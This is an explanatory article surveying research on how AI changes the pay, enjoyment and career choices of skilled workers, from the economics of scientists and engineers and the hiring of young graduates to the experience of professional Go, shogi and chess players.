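# How AI affects the motivation and careers of highly skilled workers

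## Why people choose demanding intellectual careers

Careers such as medicine, mathematics, scientific research, software engineering, translation and professional chess require years of difficult training. Pay is only one reason people choose them. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do a good deal of this work, which could discourage talented people from entering these careers, staying in them or enjoying them.

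People choosing intellectual careers in late 2026 know that AI can write software, translate, and read medical scans, and that this year it proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. A student who began a doctorate this autumn will finish in the early 2030s and has to guess what a trained person's skills will be worth by then. Economists and psychologists studied career choice long before these advances, and their findings are the best starting point for judging what AI might change.

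### Pay, status and enjoyment

The most visible reward of skilled work is pay. Labour economists call the gap between the earnings of more and less skilled workers the skill premium, and much of their research on technology is about whether new machines widen it (the idea of skill-biased technical change). Skilled work also tends to bring security, through tenure or professional licensing, and status among colleagues and outsiders. Other rewards are enjoyment of the work itself and the sense that it matters. AI could affect some of these rewards and not others. Radiologists might still be paid well after the interesting part of their job disappears, and mathematicians might enjoy proving theorems as much as ever when nobody is willing to pay for it.

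For a long time, economists gave little weight to enjoyment and meaning in work. In the standard model, as Nikolova (2025) describes it in *Work Orientations and Economics*, people find effort unpleasant and put up with it for the income. If this model were complete, AI would affect career choice only through wages and hours.

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something because the activity itself is rewarding, without needing pay or status. Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory ties intrinsic motivation to three basic needs: autonomy (experiencing one's actions as one's own), competence (feeling effective and able to meet the demands of the task) and relatedness (feeling connected to other people). Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, review research in education and conclude that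 support for these needs strengthens intrinsic motivation across school levels and cultures. The theory also covers people who don't find a task fun but do it because they believe it is important. It classes their motivation as extrinsic, but much closer to intrinsic motivation than working for a bonus is.

Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, report an argument from one contributor to a research workshop that people satisfy all three needs in self-determination theory by finding, weighing and working through knowledge for themselves, so heavy dependence on AI puts all three at risk. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks from occupations they knew well, and compared the ratings with a patent-based index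 of how far AI could do or speed up each task. Workers associated the more exposed tasks with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with relationships, emotional awareness and meeting people in person. AI therefore seems to reach the tasks that supply autonomy sooner than those that supply relatedness. The evidence is thin, however, because some tasks had only three raters and the workers described tasks as they do them now, not as they would feel with AI doing part of them.

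People also differ in what they want from work. *Jobs, Careers, and Callings* (Wrzesniewski, McCauley and colleagues, 1997) distinguishes three ways of seeing it. A person with a job works for the money and the life it pays for. A person with a career works for promotion and the recognition that comes with it. A person with a calling sees the work as part of who they are, and as worth doing for its own sake or for others. The psychologists asked 196 university employees, from clerical staff to professionals, how closely a short portrait of each type fitted them. The sample divided roughly into thirds, as did a subgroup of 24 administrative assistants in similar positions, which suggests that occupation alone does not determine how a person sees their work.

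Later researchers have questioned whether the three types are really separate. Some treat job and calling as opposite ends of one scale and career ambition as a separate scale. In a survey of more than 2,000 Dutch workers, Nikolova found instead that job and calling were distinct, so the same person can care a lot about both the money and the mission. Callings also fade over time. A group of amateur musicians lost some of their sense of calling over seven years, even those who started with a strong one, and most of the Chinese students in another study lost some of theirs when they moved from university into work. Some of the disenchantment among people who began their careers in the early 2020s would therefore have happened without AI.

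### What scientists give up to do science

If enjoyment and meaning are real rewards, people should accept less money to have them. This is hard to test because able people tend to get both better pay and more interesting jobs, so comparing different workers can make it look as if interesting work pays more. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He studied biologists looking for a permanent position after a first postdoctoral job, who often hold several offers at once.

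Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, lays out the reasoning. Let γ stand for a scientist's ability, which employers can see and the economist cannot. Let SCI equal 1 if the employer lets its researchers take part in open science and 0 if it does not. The wage is then

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ) × SCI

Here β₀ is the value of ability to any employer, βₛ is the extra productivity an employer gains by taking part in science, φ is the scientist's share of that gain, and αₛ is the strength of the scientist's taste for science. The science-minded job pays less whenever the taste, αₛ, is larger than the scientist's share of the gain, φβₛ. Comparing one person's offers holds γ constant, which avoids mixing this effect with differences in γ between people.

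Stern's main sample was 164 job offers to 66 biologists. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the researcher could publish, how strongly the employer rewarded publishing, and whether the researcher could continue existing projects. Among the offers each person received, the more science-oriented ones carried lower salaries. This expected trade-off did not appear in comparisons across people, where the estimate had the wrong sign. The within-person result held when Stern excluded academic jobs. Accepted and rejected offers looked alike, which gives some reassurance that the rejected ones were serious. Still, the sample is small, and the finding rests entirely on the within-person comparison.

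A biologist who takes less money in order to publish may be building a reputation that will raise their earnings later. *The Price of Silence* (Sauermann and Roach) points out that such a person may demand higher wages in the future or leave for a better-paid position. Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in the chance to publish. The answers varied widely, and a significant share of the scientists cared little about publishing or regarded it as a burden. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014), which drew on more than 1,900 doctoral candidates, also found that some would not accept lower pay in order to publish. The abler scientists among the 1,400 wanted more money to give up publishing, because they valued it more. Publishing is only one part of what people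 like about science. But if the same pattern holds for the rest of it, a technology that spoils the enjoyable part of research would hurt the most talented people most, and they are also likely to have the best alternatives.

### The decision to enter

An invented example shows how these rewards combine with risk. A student is deciding whether to train as a researcher, and all figures are in thousands a year. A permanent research post would be worth 150 to her, made up of 100 in pay and 50 in enjoyment and meaning (that is, she would give up 50 in pay to have them). Her chance of getting such a post is 0.30. If she fails, she falls back on work worth 80. Another career, which she could start now, is worth 95. Entering research is worth

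0.30 × 150 + 0.70 × 80 = 45 + 56 = 101

so she enters. Now suppose AI lets universities manage with fewer researchers and her chance falls to 0.20. Entering is worth 30 + 64 = 94, and she takes the other career. Or suppose the chance stays at 0.30 but AI does the parts she likes, and enjoyment and meaning halve to 25. The post is now worth 125, entering is worth 37.5 + 56 = 93.5, and she again goes elsewhere. Either change is enough to turn her away.

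The salary of a permanent researcher stayed at 100 in both cases, so someone who looked only at wages would see no problem in the profession and could not explain why the student stayed out. If AI also lowered the value of the other career from 95 to 90, she would choose research even with the chance at 0.20. A student who valued enjoyment and meaning at 100 instead of 50 would also enter at that chance, even if the alternative stayed at 95, because entering would be worth 104 to her. AI first deters people who were already close to undecided.

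A chance of 0.30 is plausible. Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, cite a figure for American biomedical researchers who began prestigious fellowships between 1992 and 1994 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Eight years later, 27% of them held tenured or tenure-track positions. Few students calculate their chances, though, or have the data to do so. Williams reports the economist Paula Stephan's view that people choose scientific careers because they love the subject, and seldom know what became of recent graduates. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a report on the market for scientists with doctorates, adds that students may overestimate their ability relative to others'. Students decide based on the chance they believe they have, so a widespread belief that AI will take the posts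 can keep people out whether or not it turns out to be true.

### Shortage and glut

When many students make the same career choice in the same year, they change the market they were trying to predict. The best-known account of this is the economist Richard Freeman's *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). Suppose bad news puts students off engineering. The supply of graduates holds steady for about four years, because students already in training are still finishing. Then a small class graduates, employers compete for it, and starting salaries rise. The high salaries draw a large class into engineering schools. Four years later there are too many engineers, salaries drop, and enrolment falls again. On a chart of supply and demand, the path winds inward like a spider's web, which gives the model its name.

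The cycle can also begin with a sudden rise in demand. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) uses the founding of NASA in 1958 as its example. Employers complain of a shortage for about four years, until the students attracted by higher pay begin to graduate. Then wages drop and people start to talk of a glut.

Freeman put the mechanism into equations, which Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, restates. In simplified form:

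first-year enrolment = a₁ × (engineers' starting salary) − a₂ × (pay in other professions) + a₃ × (last year's enrolment)

starting salary = −c₀ × (number of new graduates) + c₁ × (research and development spending) + c₂ × (output of durable goods)

Substituting the second equation into the first shows how the cycle works. A large graduating class lowers the starting salary, and the lower salary shrinks the next entering class. Syverson fitted the model to American data up to 1986 and found that it followed enrolment closely. This is a fair test because enrolment varied widely. First-year numbers fell to about 30,000 after 1948, reached 80,000 in the 1950s, dipped and recovered in the 1960s, slumped in the early 1970s and peaked in 1982. Salaries and research spending explained much of this variation, but the size of the college-age population did not explain it to a significant degree.

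Economists disagree about how short-sighted students are. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that engineering enrolment is very sensitive to career prospects, but that a model in which students look ahead fits the data reasonably well. Such students expect crowded engineering schools to lead to a crowded job market, so they hold back early and enrolment swings less. Biomedical doctoral students seem closer to the short-sighted students Freeman described. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that when the NIH budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 2003, a 1% rise in the current relative pay of biomedical scientists was associated with about 3.4% more students starting doctorates. Many of those students graduated just as the funding stopped growing. Doctorates take longer than engineering degrees, so it is harder for students to predict the job market they will graduate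 into.

The cobweb model gives people worried about AI some reason for optimism, because if too many people are scared away, pay should rise and bring them back. In the invented example, raising the researcher's salary from 100 to just over 105 would win the student back in either case. But the model assumes that employers still need people to do the work. Syverson made this assumption explicit, noting that if a technological breakthrough sharply changed the number of engineers the economy needs, the model's coefficients would have to be estimated again. If AI substitutes for the missing entrants, a small graduating class creates no shortage to push salaries up. Higher pay would therefore bring people back only where they had become more pessimistic than the demand for their work justifies.

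### What people say and what they do

Judging whether that has happened requires evidence about what people are choosing. Researchers should distinguish between stated intentions, which people report in surveys, and actual choices, which appear in records of applications, enrolment and employment.

Career intentions change for reasons unrelated to AI. Inside Higher Ed, a news site on universities, reported on a study that followed a cohort of doctoral students at 39 American research universities. The vast majority began their training interested in an academic career, but over time that share fell to 55%, and a quarter of the students lost all interest in academia. A survey of fourth-year students will find many of them disillusioned in any year, and a survey taken after a run of startling AI results may reflect a passing mood. People can also say they might leave without having to act on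 it. The 1,400 life scientists who named a price for giving up publishing were answering a hypothetical question, whereas Stern's biologists had job offers that were legally binding on the firms.

Records of actual choices have a different weakness in that they rarely show the reasons. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that each additional doctoral place with NIH funding brought in about one additional student, so a fall in enrolment can reflect fewer funded places as easily as discouraged applicants. The Economic Innovation Group's *How students and recent grads are responding to the rise of AI* notes that enrolment in computer science fell while enrolment in engineering rose. The usual measures class both fields as highly exposed to AI, so exposure alone cannot explain the difference. Records are also slower than surveys, which can detect a change of mind within weeks. The enrolment figures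 that would confirm the change can take a year to arrive, and a smaller class of new doctorates appears five or six years after that.

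## How labour economists measure which skills a technology rewards

For decades, labour economists have used records of pay and employment to find out which workers a new technology helps. These records come out every month, sooner than enrolment figures. Economists first compared the wages of graduates and non-graduates, then studied the separate tasks that make up a job. Since AI became able to write, they have also used payroll records detailed enough to track 23-year-olds in a single occupation.

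### The supply of graduates and the demand for them

The oldest of these methods treats the skill premium as a price, which depends on how many skilled workers there are and how much employers want them. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963–1987*, used a simple version of the idea:

ln(w₁ / w₂) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(x₁ / x₂)]

Here w₁ is the average weekly wage of college graduates and w₂ that of high-school graduates, so the left-hand side is the skill premium in logarithms. The amounts of college and high-school labour in the economy are x₁ and x₂, and D is employers' relative demand for graduates, whatever its cause. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers swap one kind of worker for the other. If σ is large, employers switch readily when relative pay changes slightly, so extra graduates barely lower the premium.

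Many workers fall between the two groups. Katz and Murphy looked at how the wages of people with some college moved over time, and counted each such person as 0.69 of a high-school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate. Nobody can observe D, so they assumed that it grew at a steady rate and let the data choose the rate. With 25 years of American figures they obtained

ln(w₁ / w₂) = −0.709 × ln(x₁ / x₂) + 0.033 × (year) + a constant

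The coefficient −0.709 is −1/σ, which makes σ about 1.41.

Suppose college graduates earn 1.60 times as much as high-school graduates, and their relative supply rises by 10%. The logarithm of 1.10 is 0.095, and multiplying it by −0.709 gives −0.068, so the wage ratio falls by about 6.5%, from 1.60 to 1.50. The demand trend raises the ratio by 3.3% a year, which would reverse the fall in about two years.

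The same arithmetic explains much of the history. Over the whole period, the relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5% a year, which pulled the premium down by about 3.2% a year and almost cancelled the upward trend. The premium fell in the 1970s, when supply grew faster than average, and rose in the 1980s, when supply growth slowed. If supply had grown by only 2% a year, the premium would have risen by nearly 2% a year. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz applied a similar framework to a much longer period in *The Race Between Education and Technology*. They found that American pay gaps by education were exceptionally wide at the start of the twentieth century, narrowed in stages over eight decades, and then widened so sharply that by 2005 the college premium was back at its 1915 level.

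Katz and Murphy were sceptical of their own estimate because it came from 25 observations, each dependent on earlier ones. Their equation also fits poorly from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. They showed that the same wages and quantities are consistent with different histories of demand, depending on the value of σ. If σ is small, demand for graduates grew fairly steadily, but if it is large, demand growth slowed markedly in the 1970s.

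For anyone choosing a career, the bigger limitation is that the model has only two kinds of worker. Radiologists, translators and software developers all count as college labour, so a technology that raised pay in one profession and cut it in another could leave the premium unchanged. The model also assumes that wages adjust until employers want to hire every available worker, so it doesn't cover graduates who can't find a first job. D is whatever supply doesn't explain. If AI is now changing D, the change will be visible only after several years of wage data, and the equation won't identify AI as the cause.

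### Which tasks a machine takes over

Economists often read the upward trend in D as skill-biased technical change. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, objected that this phrase labels the correlation between computers and educated labour without explaining it. They asked what computers do, and analysed each job as a collection of tasks, such as performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy.

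David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine, and so is much of what bookkeepers and telephone operators did. A task is nonroutine if people don't understand well enough how they do it to write the rules down. The economists took this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "We can know more than we can tell". Their examples of nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic, reading a scrawled cheque, solving new problems and persuading people.

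Computers affect these two kinds of task in opposite ways. A technology is a substitute for workers when it replaces their tasks, and a complement when it makes their remaining tasks more valuable. A lawyer with a fast bibliographic search does better legal research, so the search tool complements the lawyer even as it replaces the person who used to look through the index. Autor and colleagues put both effects into one equation:

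Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, R is labour spent on routine tasks, N is labour spent on nonroutine tasks, and C is computing power. In the model, computers and people are interchangeable in routine work, so C is added to R. The exponent β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production.

If β = 0.5, N = 100 and R + C = 100, an extra unit of either kind of labour adds 0.5 to output, which is what each earns in a competitive market. If cheaper computers then raise R + C to 400, an extra unit of nonroutine labour adds 1.0, while an extra unit of routine labour adds only 0.25. Workers who can do both move towards nonroutine work. Graduates are relatively better at it, so demand for graduates rises.

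To test the model, Autor and colleagues matched descriptions of job requirements from the US government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s onward, American workers spent less of their effort on routine tasks and more on nonroutine ones. This shift appeared at every level of education and was concentrated in industries that were adopting computers quickly. It was small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers had spread. The model could explain 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that came from changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same.

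By 2011, economists had noticed that employment in the United States and much of Europe was growing at the top and bottom of the pay scale, while the middle, where many clerical and production jobs had been, was shrinking as a share of the total. A model with two kinds of worker cannot show this because it has no middle group. It also implies that technology never lowers anyone's real wage, since technology in the model only makes one group or the other more productive, yet the real wages of less educated American men had fallen for long periods. In *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and David Autor instead used a model with three skill groups and a long range of tasks, in which each task goes to whichever group or machine can do it most cheaply. When machines take over tasks in the middle of the range, the displaced workers move to other tasks, and many compete for simpler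 ones, which holds down pay there.

For thirty years this research was encouraging for people planning an intellectual career, because computers took over rule-based tasks and made judgement more valuable. This depended on programmers having to write the rules. Modern AI systems learn from examples, so they can acquire skills that nobody has managed to describe, and they now drive cars through cities and read handwriting. Autor and colleagues had been careful to say that flexible, creative tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerisation. Machines still replace some tasks and complement others, but the old distinction between routine and nonroutine tasks no longer shows which they will replace and which they will complement.

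### Scoring occupations for exposure

Economists responded by trying to find the new boundary directly. They have estimated exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, in several ways.

Michael Webb, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020), compared the text of patents with job descriptions. Webb scored an occupation as highly exposed to AI if many AI patents described the same actions as the occupation's list of tasks. The method gave sensible results for older technologies, matching robots mainly to low-paid work and ordinary software to work in the middle of the pay scale. AI patents overlapped most with the tasks of well-paid, well-educated workers.

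Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, in *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), took occupational tasks from O*NET, a US government database, and asked human raters and, separately, the language model GPT-4 whether a language model would let a worker finish each task in half the time or less without loss of quality. Some tasks met this test with a chatbot alone, and others only with additional software built around the model. In their main measure of exposure, written β (unrelated to the exponent above), a task that needs only a chatbot counts fully and a task that needs extra software counts as half. An occupation with 20 equally important tasks, 6 needing only a chatbot and 8 needing extra software, scores (6 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 = 0.5. They estimated that about 80% of American workers were in occupations where language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks, and about 19% in occupations where they could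 affect at least half. Exposure again tended to rise with pay.

Well-paid occupations score high because much of their work is reading, writing, calculating and programming, all done on a computer. Cleaners and roofers work mostly with their hands, in places that change from day to day.

An exposure score does not show which way the effect will go. A tool that halves the time a lawyer spends on a contract could let the firm do without junior lawyers, or could make legal advice cheap enough that far more people buy it. The scores are also judgements about the technology as it was in 2023, when raters assessed these tasks, and AI has improved a great deal since. They are most useful for sorting occupations into groups, so that economists can study what happened to the people in each.

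### Who gains inside one occupation

The skill premium between graduates and non-graduates can hide changes among people doing the same job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied such changes among about 5,200 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company gradually introduced an AI assistant that monitored customer chats and suggested replies, so the researchers could compare agents who had the tool with similar agents who did not have it yet.

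Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, in both speed and quality. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant performed about as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. A plausible reason for the difference is that the assistant was trained on the chats of the company's best agents, so beginners picked up their habits.

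The study is good evidence about productivity, but it measured the output of people who already had the job, so it doesn't show whether beginners will find it easier to get hired. If the number of customer problems stays fixed and each agent solves 15% more, the company needs about 13% fewer agents. Whether it hires fewer beginners, or more because they are now so productive, depends on how much more support customers want when support gets cheaper.

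David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025) proposes treating a job as a bundle of tasks that one person has to be able to do. The job's pay depends on the scarcity of people who can do its hardest tasks. When a machine removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is more demanding, so fewer people qualify, employment shrinks, and pay rises for those who stay. When a machine removes the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment grows and pay falls.

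Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did plenty of routine work in 1980, but automation affected them differently. Computers took over the accounting clerks' simpler bookkeeping and left them with the harder problems, and over the following decades their numbers fell while their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the part of their job that had required skill, and their numbers grew while their pay fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across American occupations over four decades. This helps explain why automating routine tasks often reduced employment in an occupation while raising its wages, which had puzzled economists.

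Which tasks a technology removes affects motivation as well as pay. Removing the easy tasks can make a job more absorbing for people who already have it, but can also take away the work beginners learn from. Removing the expert tasks opens the job to more people and lowers the value of a skill that others spent ten years acquiring. Either change could discourage a talented student, the first by making the job harder to get and the second by making it less worth having.

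### What payroll records show about young workers

The most closely watched evidence on beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a study first released in August 2025. The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper converts job titles into standard occupations, which it sorts into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' measure of exposure.

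Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no sign of mass displacement overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier. Workers over 35 showed no comparable gap.

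This gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs, including through dismissal, fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations, but on this evidence salaries have held steady while the chance of getting a first job has dropped.

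Brynjolfsson and colleagues also studied how people use AI, using data from the Anthropic Economic Index. The index classifies conversations with the AI model Claude by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works on it with the model (complementary use). Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew more slowly where automation was more common, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation, and this association weakened steadily with age. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for codified knowledge, which textbooks and degrees teach, and complements tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. New graduates have a lot of codified knowledge but very little tacit knowledge. This explanation remains only a suggestion, because the link with codified knowledge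 disappears when they control for the share of graduates in an occupation.

Technological change is seniority-biased when it raises demand for experienced workers relative to beginners in the same occupation. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) point out that many white-collar careers begin with tasks that are dull but take thought, such as debugging code or reviewing legal documents, and that AI is especially good at these. They studied the online résumés of nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised jobs for people to integrate it into the business. From early 2023, junior employment in those firms fell relative to other firms, again because of slower hiring, while senior employment kept rising. Firms do not adopt AI at random, however. A company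 that is already reorganising, or moving towards a smaller and more experienced staff, may be more likely both to adopt AI and to hire fewer juniors.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, teaching and journalism, and linked their answers to government records of earnings and hours. Most employers encouraged chatbot use, and users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average. Yet the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

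The Danish and American results conflict less than they appear to. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who already had jobs, and the American payroll data also show little change in pay and no comparable gap for experienced workers. Comparing the earnings of people with jobs misses those who were never hired. The Danish data stop in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could finish long tasks on their own, whereas the American gap kept widening until mid-2026. The Danish results do weaken the claim that AI had already transformed exposed occupations by 2024.

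### Other explanations for the missing beginners

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic were cutting back at about the same time. Either could have hurt young office workers even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured a causal effect, but they tested several rival explanations. For workers aged 22 to 25, they compared employment growth in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, then repeated the comparison holding other characteristics of the occupations constant.

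| Characteristic held constant | Gap in employment growth, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Occupations sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected the production of goods, so it may miss how expensive borrowing hurt software and consulting firms after 2022. Over-hiring by technology companies also explains little, since the pattern remains when the researchers exclude those companies or all computer occupations.

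Education is a more serious alternative explanation. Holding the share of graduates constant halves the gap, and with all three controls the estimate is no longer statistically significant. These results are hard to interpret because exposure and education are almost the same thing at the extremes. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If AI replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. But if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better measure of AI's effect. There is some evidence that young graduates' difficulties began before both the pandemic and generative AI. All4Ed (2026), an education policy group, summarises research by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, who found that young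 graduates' unemployment advantage over high-school leavers had shrunk to its smallest since the late 1970s, mainly because the rate at which graduates find jobs had been falling for decades.

The pandemic distorted the trend. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. By late 2022 it had returned to its 2018–2019 level, so the end of a pandemic boom could explain the first 13 points of the fall. The other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level, further than the end of a boom alone should have taken it.

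The 19% figure is probably too large for the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only about 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers did well in the national survey. Young people whom large private firms stopped hiring may have found work in schools, hospitals or small companies that the payroll sample covers poorly. For a law or computing graduate, the agreement in office work matters most.

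The education result and the national survey make it unsafe to attribute the whole gap to AI. But in occupations where people hand tasks over to AI, hiring of the youngest workers has slowed increasingly for more than three years, which is hard to explain unless AI played some part. The fall was also steepest in the American states where people use Claude most.

In November 2026, researchers at the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, estimated how many white-collar jobs the US would have if employment had kept growing at its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), an article in Axios, reports that the trend gives about 33.4 million jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million. The difference is 1.5 million "missing" jobs. About 700,000 of that gap comes from a fall in white-collar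 employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The remainder is growth that the trend predicted but that didn't happen.

This is weaker evidence than the payroll study because it compares employment with a projected level. The shortfall is about 4.5% of that level, and a slowdown in white-collar employment growth of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since 2019 would explain all of it, whatever the cause. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may have contributed. However, they find that the gap came from companies hiring fewer workers rather than laying them off, which matches the payroll records. They also find that in industries where AI is widespread, the share of job adverts aimed at beginners in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed across the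 broader economy.

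## Professional Go, shogi and chess players

Office workers have lived with capable AI for only a few years, but professional board-game players have faced machines better than any human for much longer. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Computers took longer to beat professionals at shogi, or Japanese chess, partly because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, which greatly increases the number of possible moves. *AI, Ageing and Brain-Work Productivity* (Yamamura and Hayashi, 2022) dates the first defeat of a professional shogi player to 2013. In 2017 a program won both its games against Amahiko Sato, who held the Meijin, the most valuable shogi title. AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

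Players in all three games now know that a program they can run on their own computer plays better than they ever will. Some have left professional play, many have improved, and people still pay to watch professionals play.

### Why Lee Sedol retired

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. Lee began at five, taught by his father, a schoolteacher on a small island. He turned professional at 12 and reached 9-dan, the highest grade, by 20, according to The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times interview. Fortune's *Korean Player Beats AlphaGo* (2016) reported that experts had thought a program was at least a decade from beating a professional, until AlphaGo beat a European champion in 2015. Lee still expected to win all five of his games against AlphaGo.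 He lost the first three, won the fourth and lost the last.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee Sedol as saying that AlphaGo made him question human creativity and realise that he had to study Go more. But in 2019 he resigned from the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go) and ended his 25-year career with a match against another program, HanDol. According to Park (2026), in *If AI can find the answers, what's left for us to figure out?*, Lee retired because becoming the top player would no longer mean being the best.

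In 2024 Lee Sedol said that losing to AI meant, in a sense, that "my entire world was collapsing", and that he retired because he could no longer enjoy playing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He also said that people had lost much of their awe of creativity and originality since AI arrived. In February 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he had learned Go as an art but that it had become "a mind sport". "If you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art", he said, in a passage quoted on a computer-chess forum by towforce (2026). In his memoir he asks what a professional is for in a game with a predetermined answer, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*.

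None of these reasons is about money, since Lee could have kept competing against other people for the same prizes. Psychologists who study motivation would say he lost his sense of competence, but only because of the standard he used. Players who hope to find the best moves anyone has ever played can no longer feel as competent as before, but those who want to beat other people still can.

This is one man's account, much of it given years later. Lee was in his mid-thirties when he retired, and chess players' results peak at about 21, so he might have stopped soon anyway. In a 2020 television interview, reported by The Asia Business Daily, he said only that AlphaGo had influenced the decision. He has also spoken favourably of AI. At an AI company's event in March 2026, he spoke of an era of collaboration and said that AI could make Go easier to learn, according to Kim's *Can't stop AI in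 Go*.

### How play changed

Most professionals kept playing, and they got better. Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program much stronger than any human, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. The quality of the moves changed relatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

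They also measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that created a sequence nobody had played before. If the first nine moves had occurred in an earlier game but the first ten had not, the tenth was the novel move. Novel moves came earlier in the game once superhuman programs existed. Before then, they scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar moves on the index of move quality. Familiar moves later improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.1, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

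Some players memorised what the programs would play, as Lee's remark about the answer key suggests, but memory cannot account for all of the improvement. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had reached a sequence with no precedent by move 21, so players could hardly have memorised the right replies. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. The study has no comparison group of players without AI, so it infers AI's effect from the timing of the improvement.

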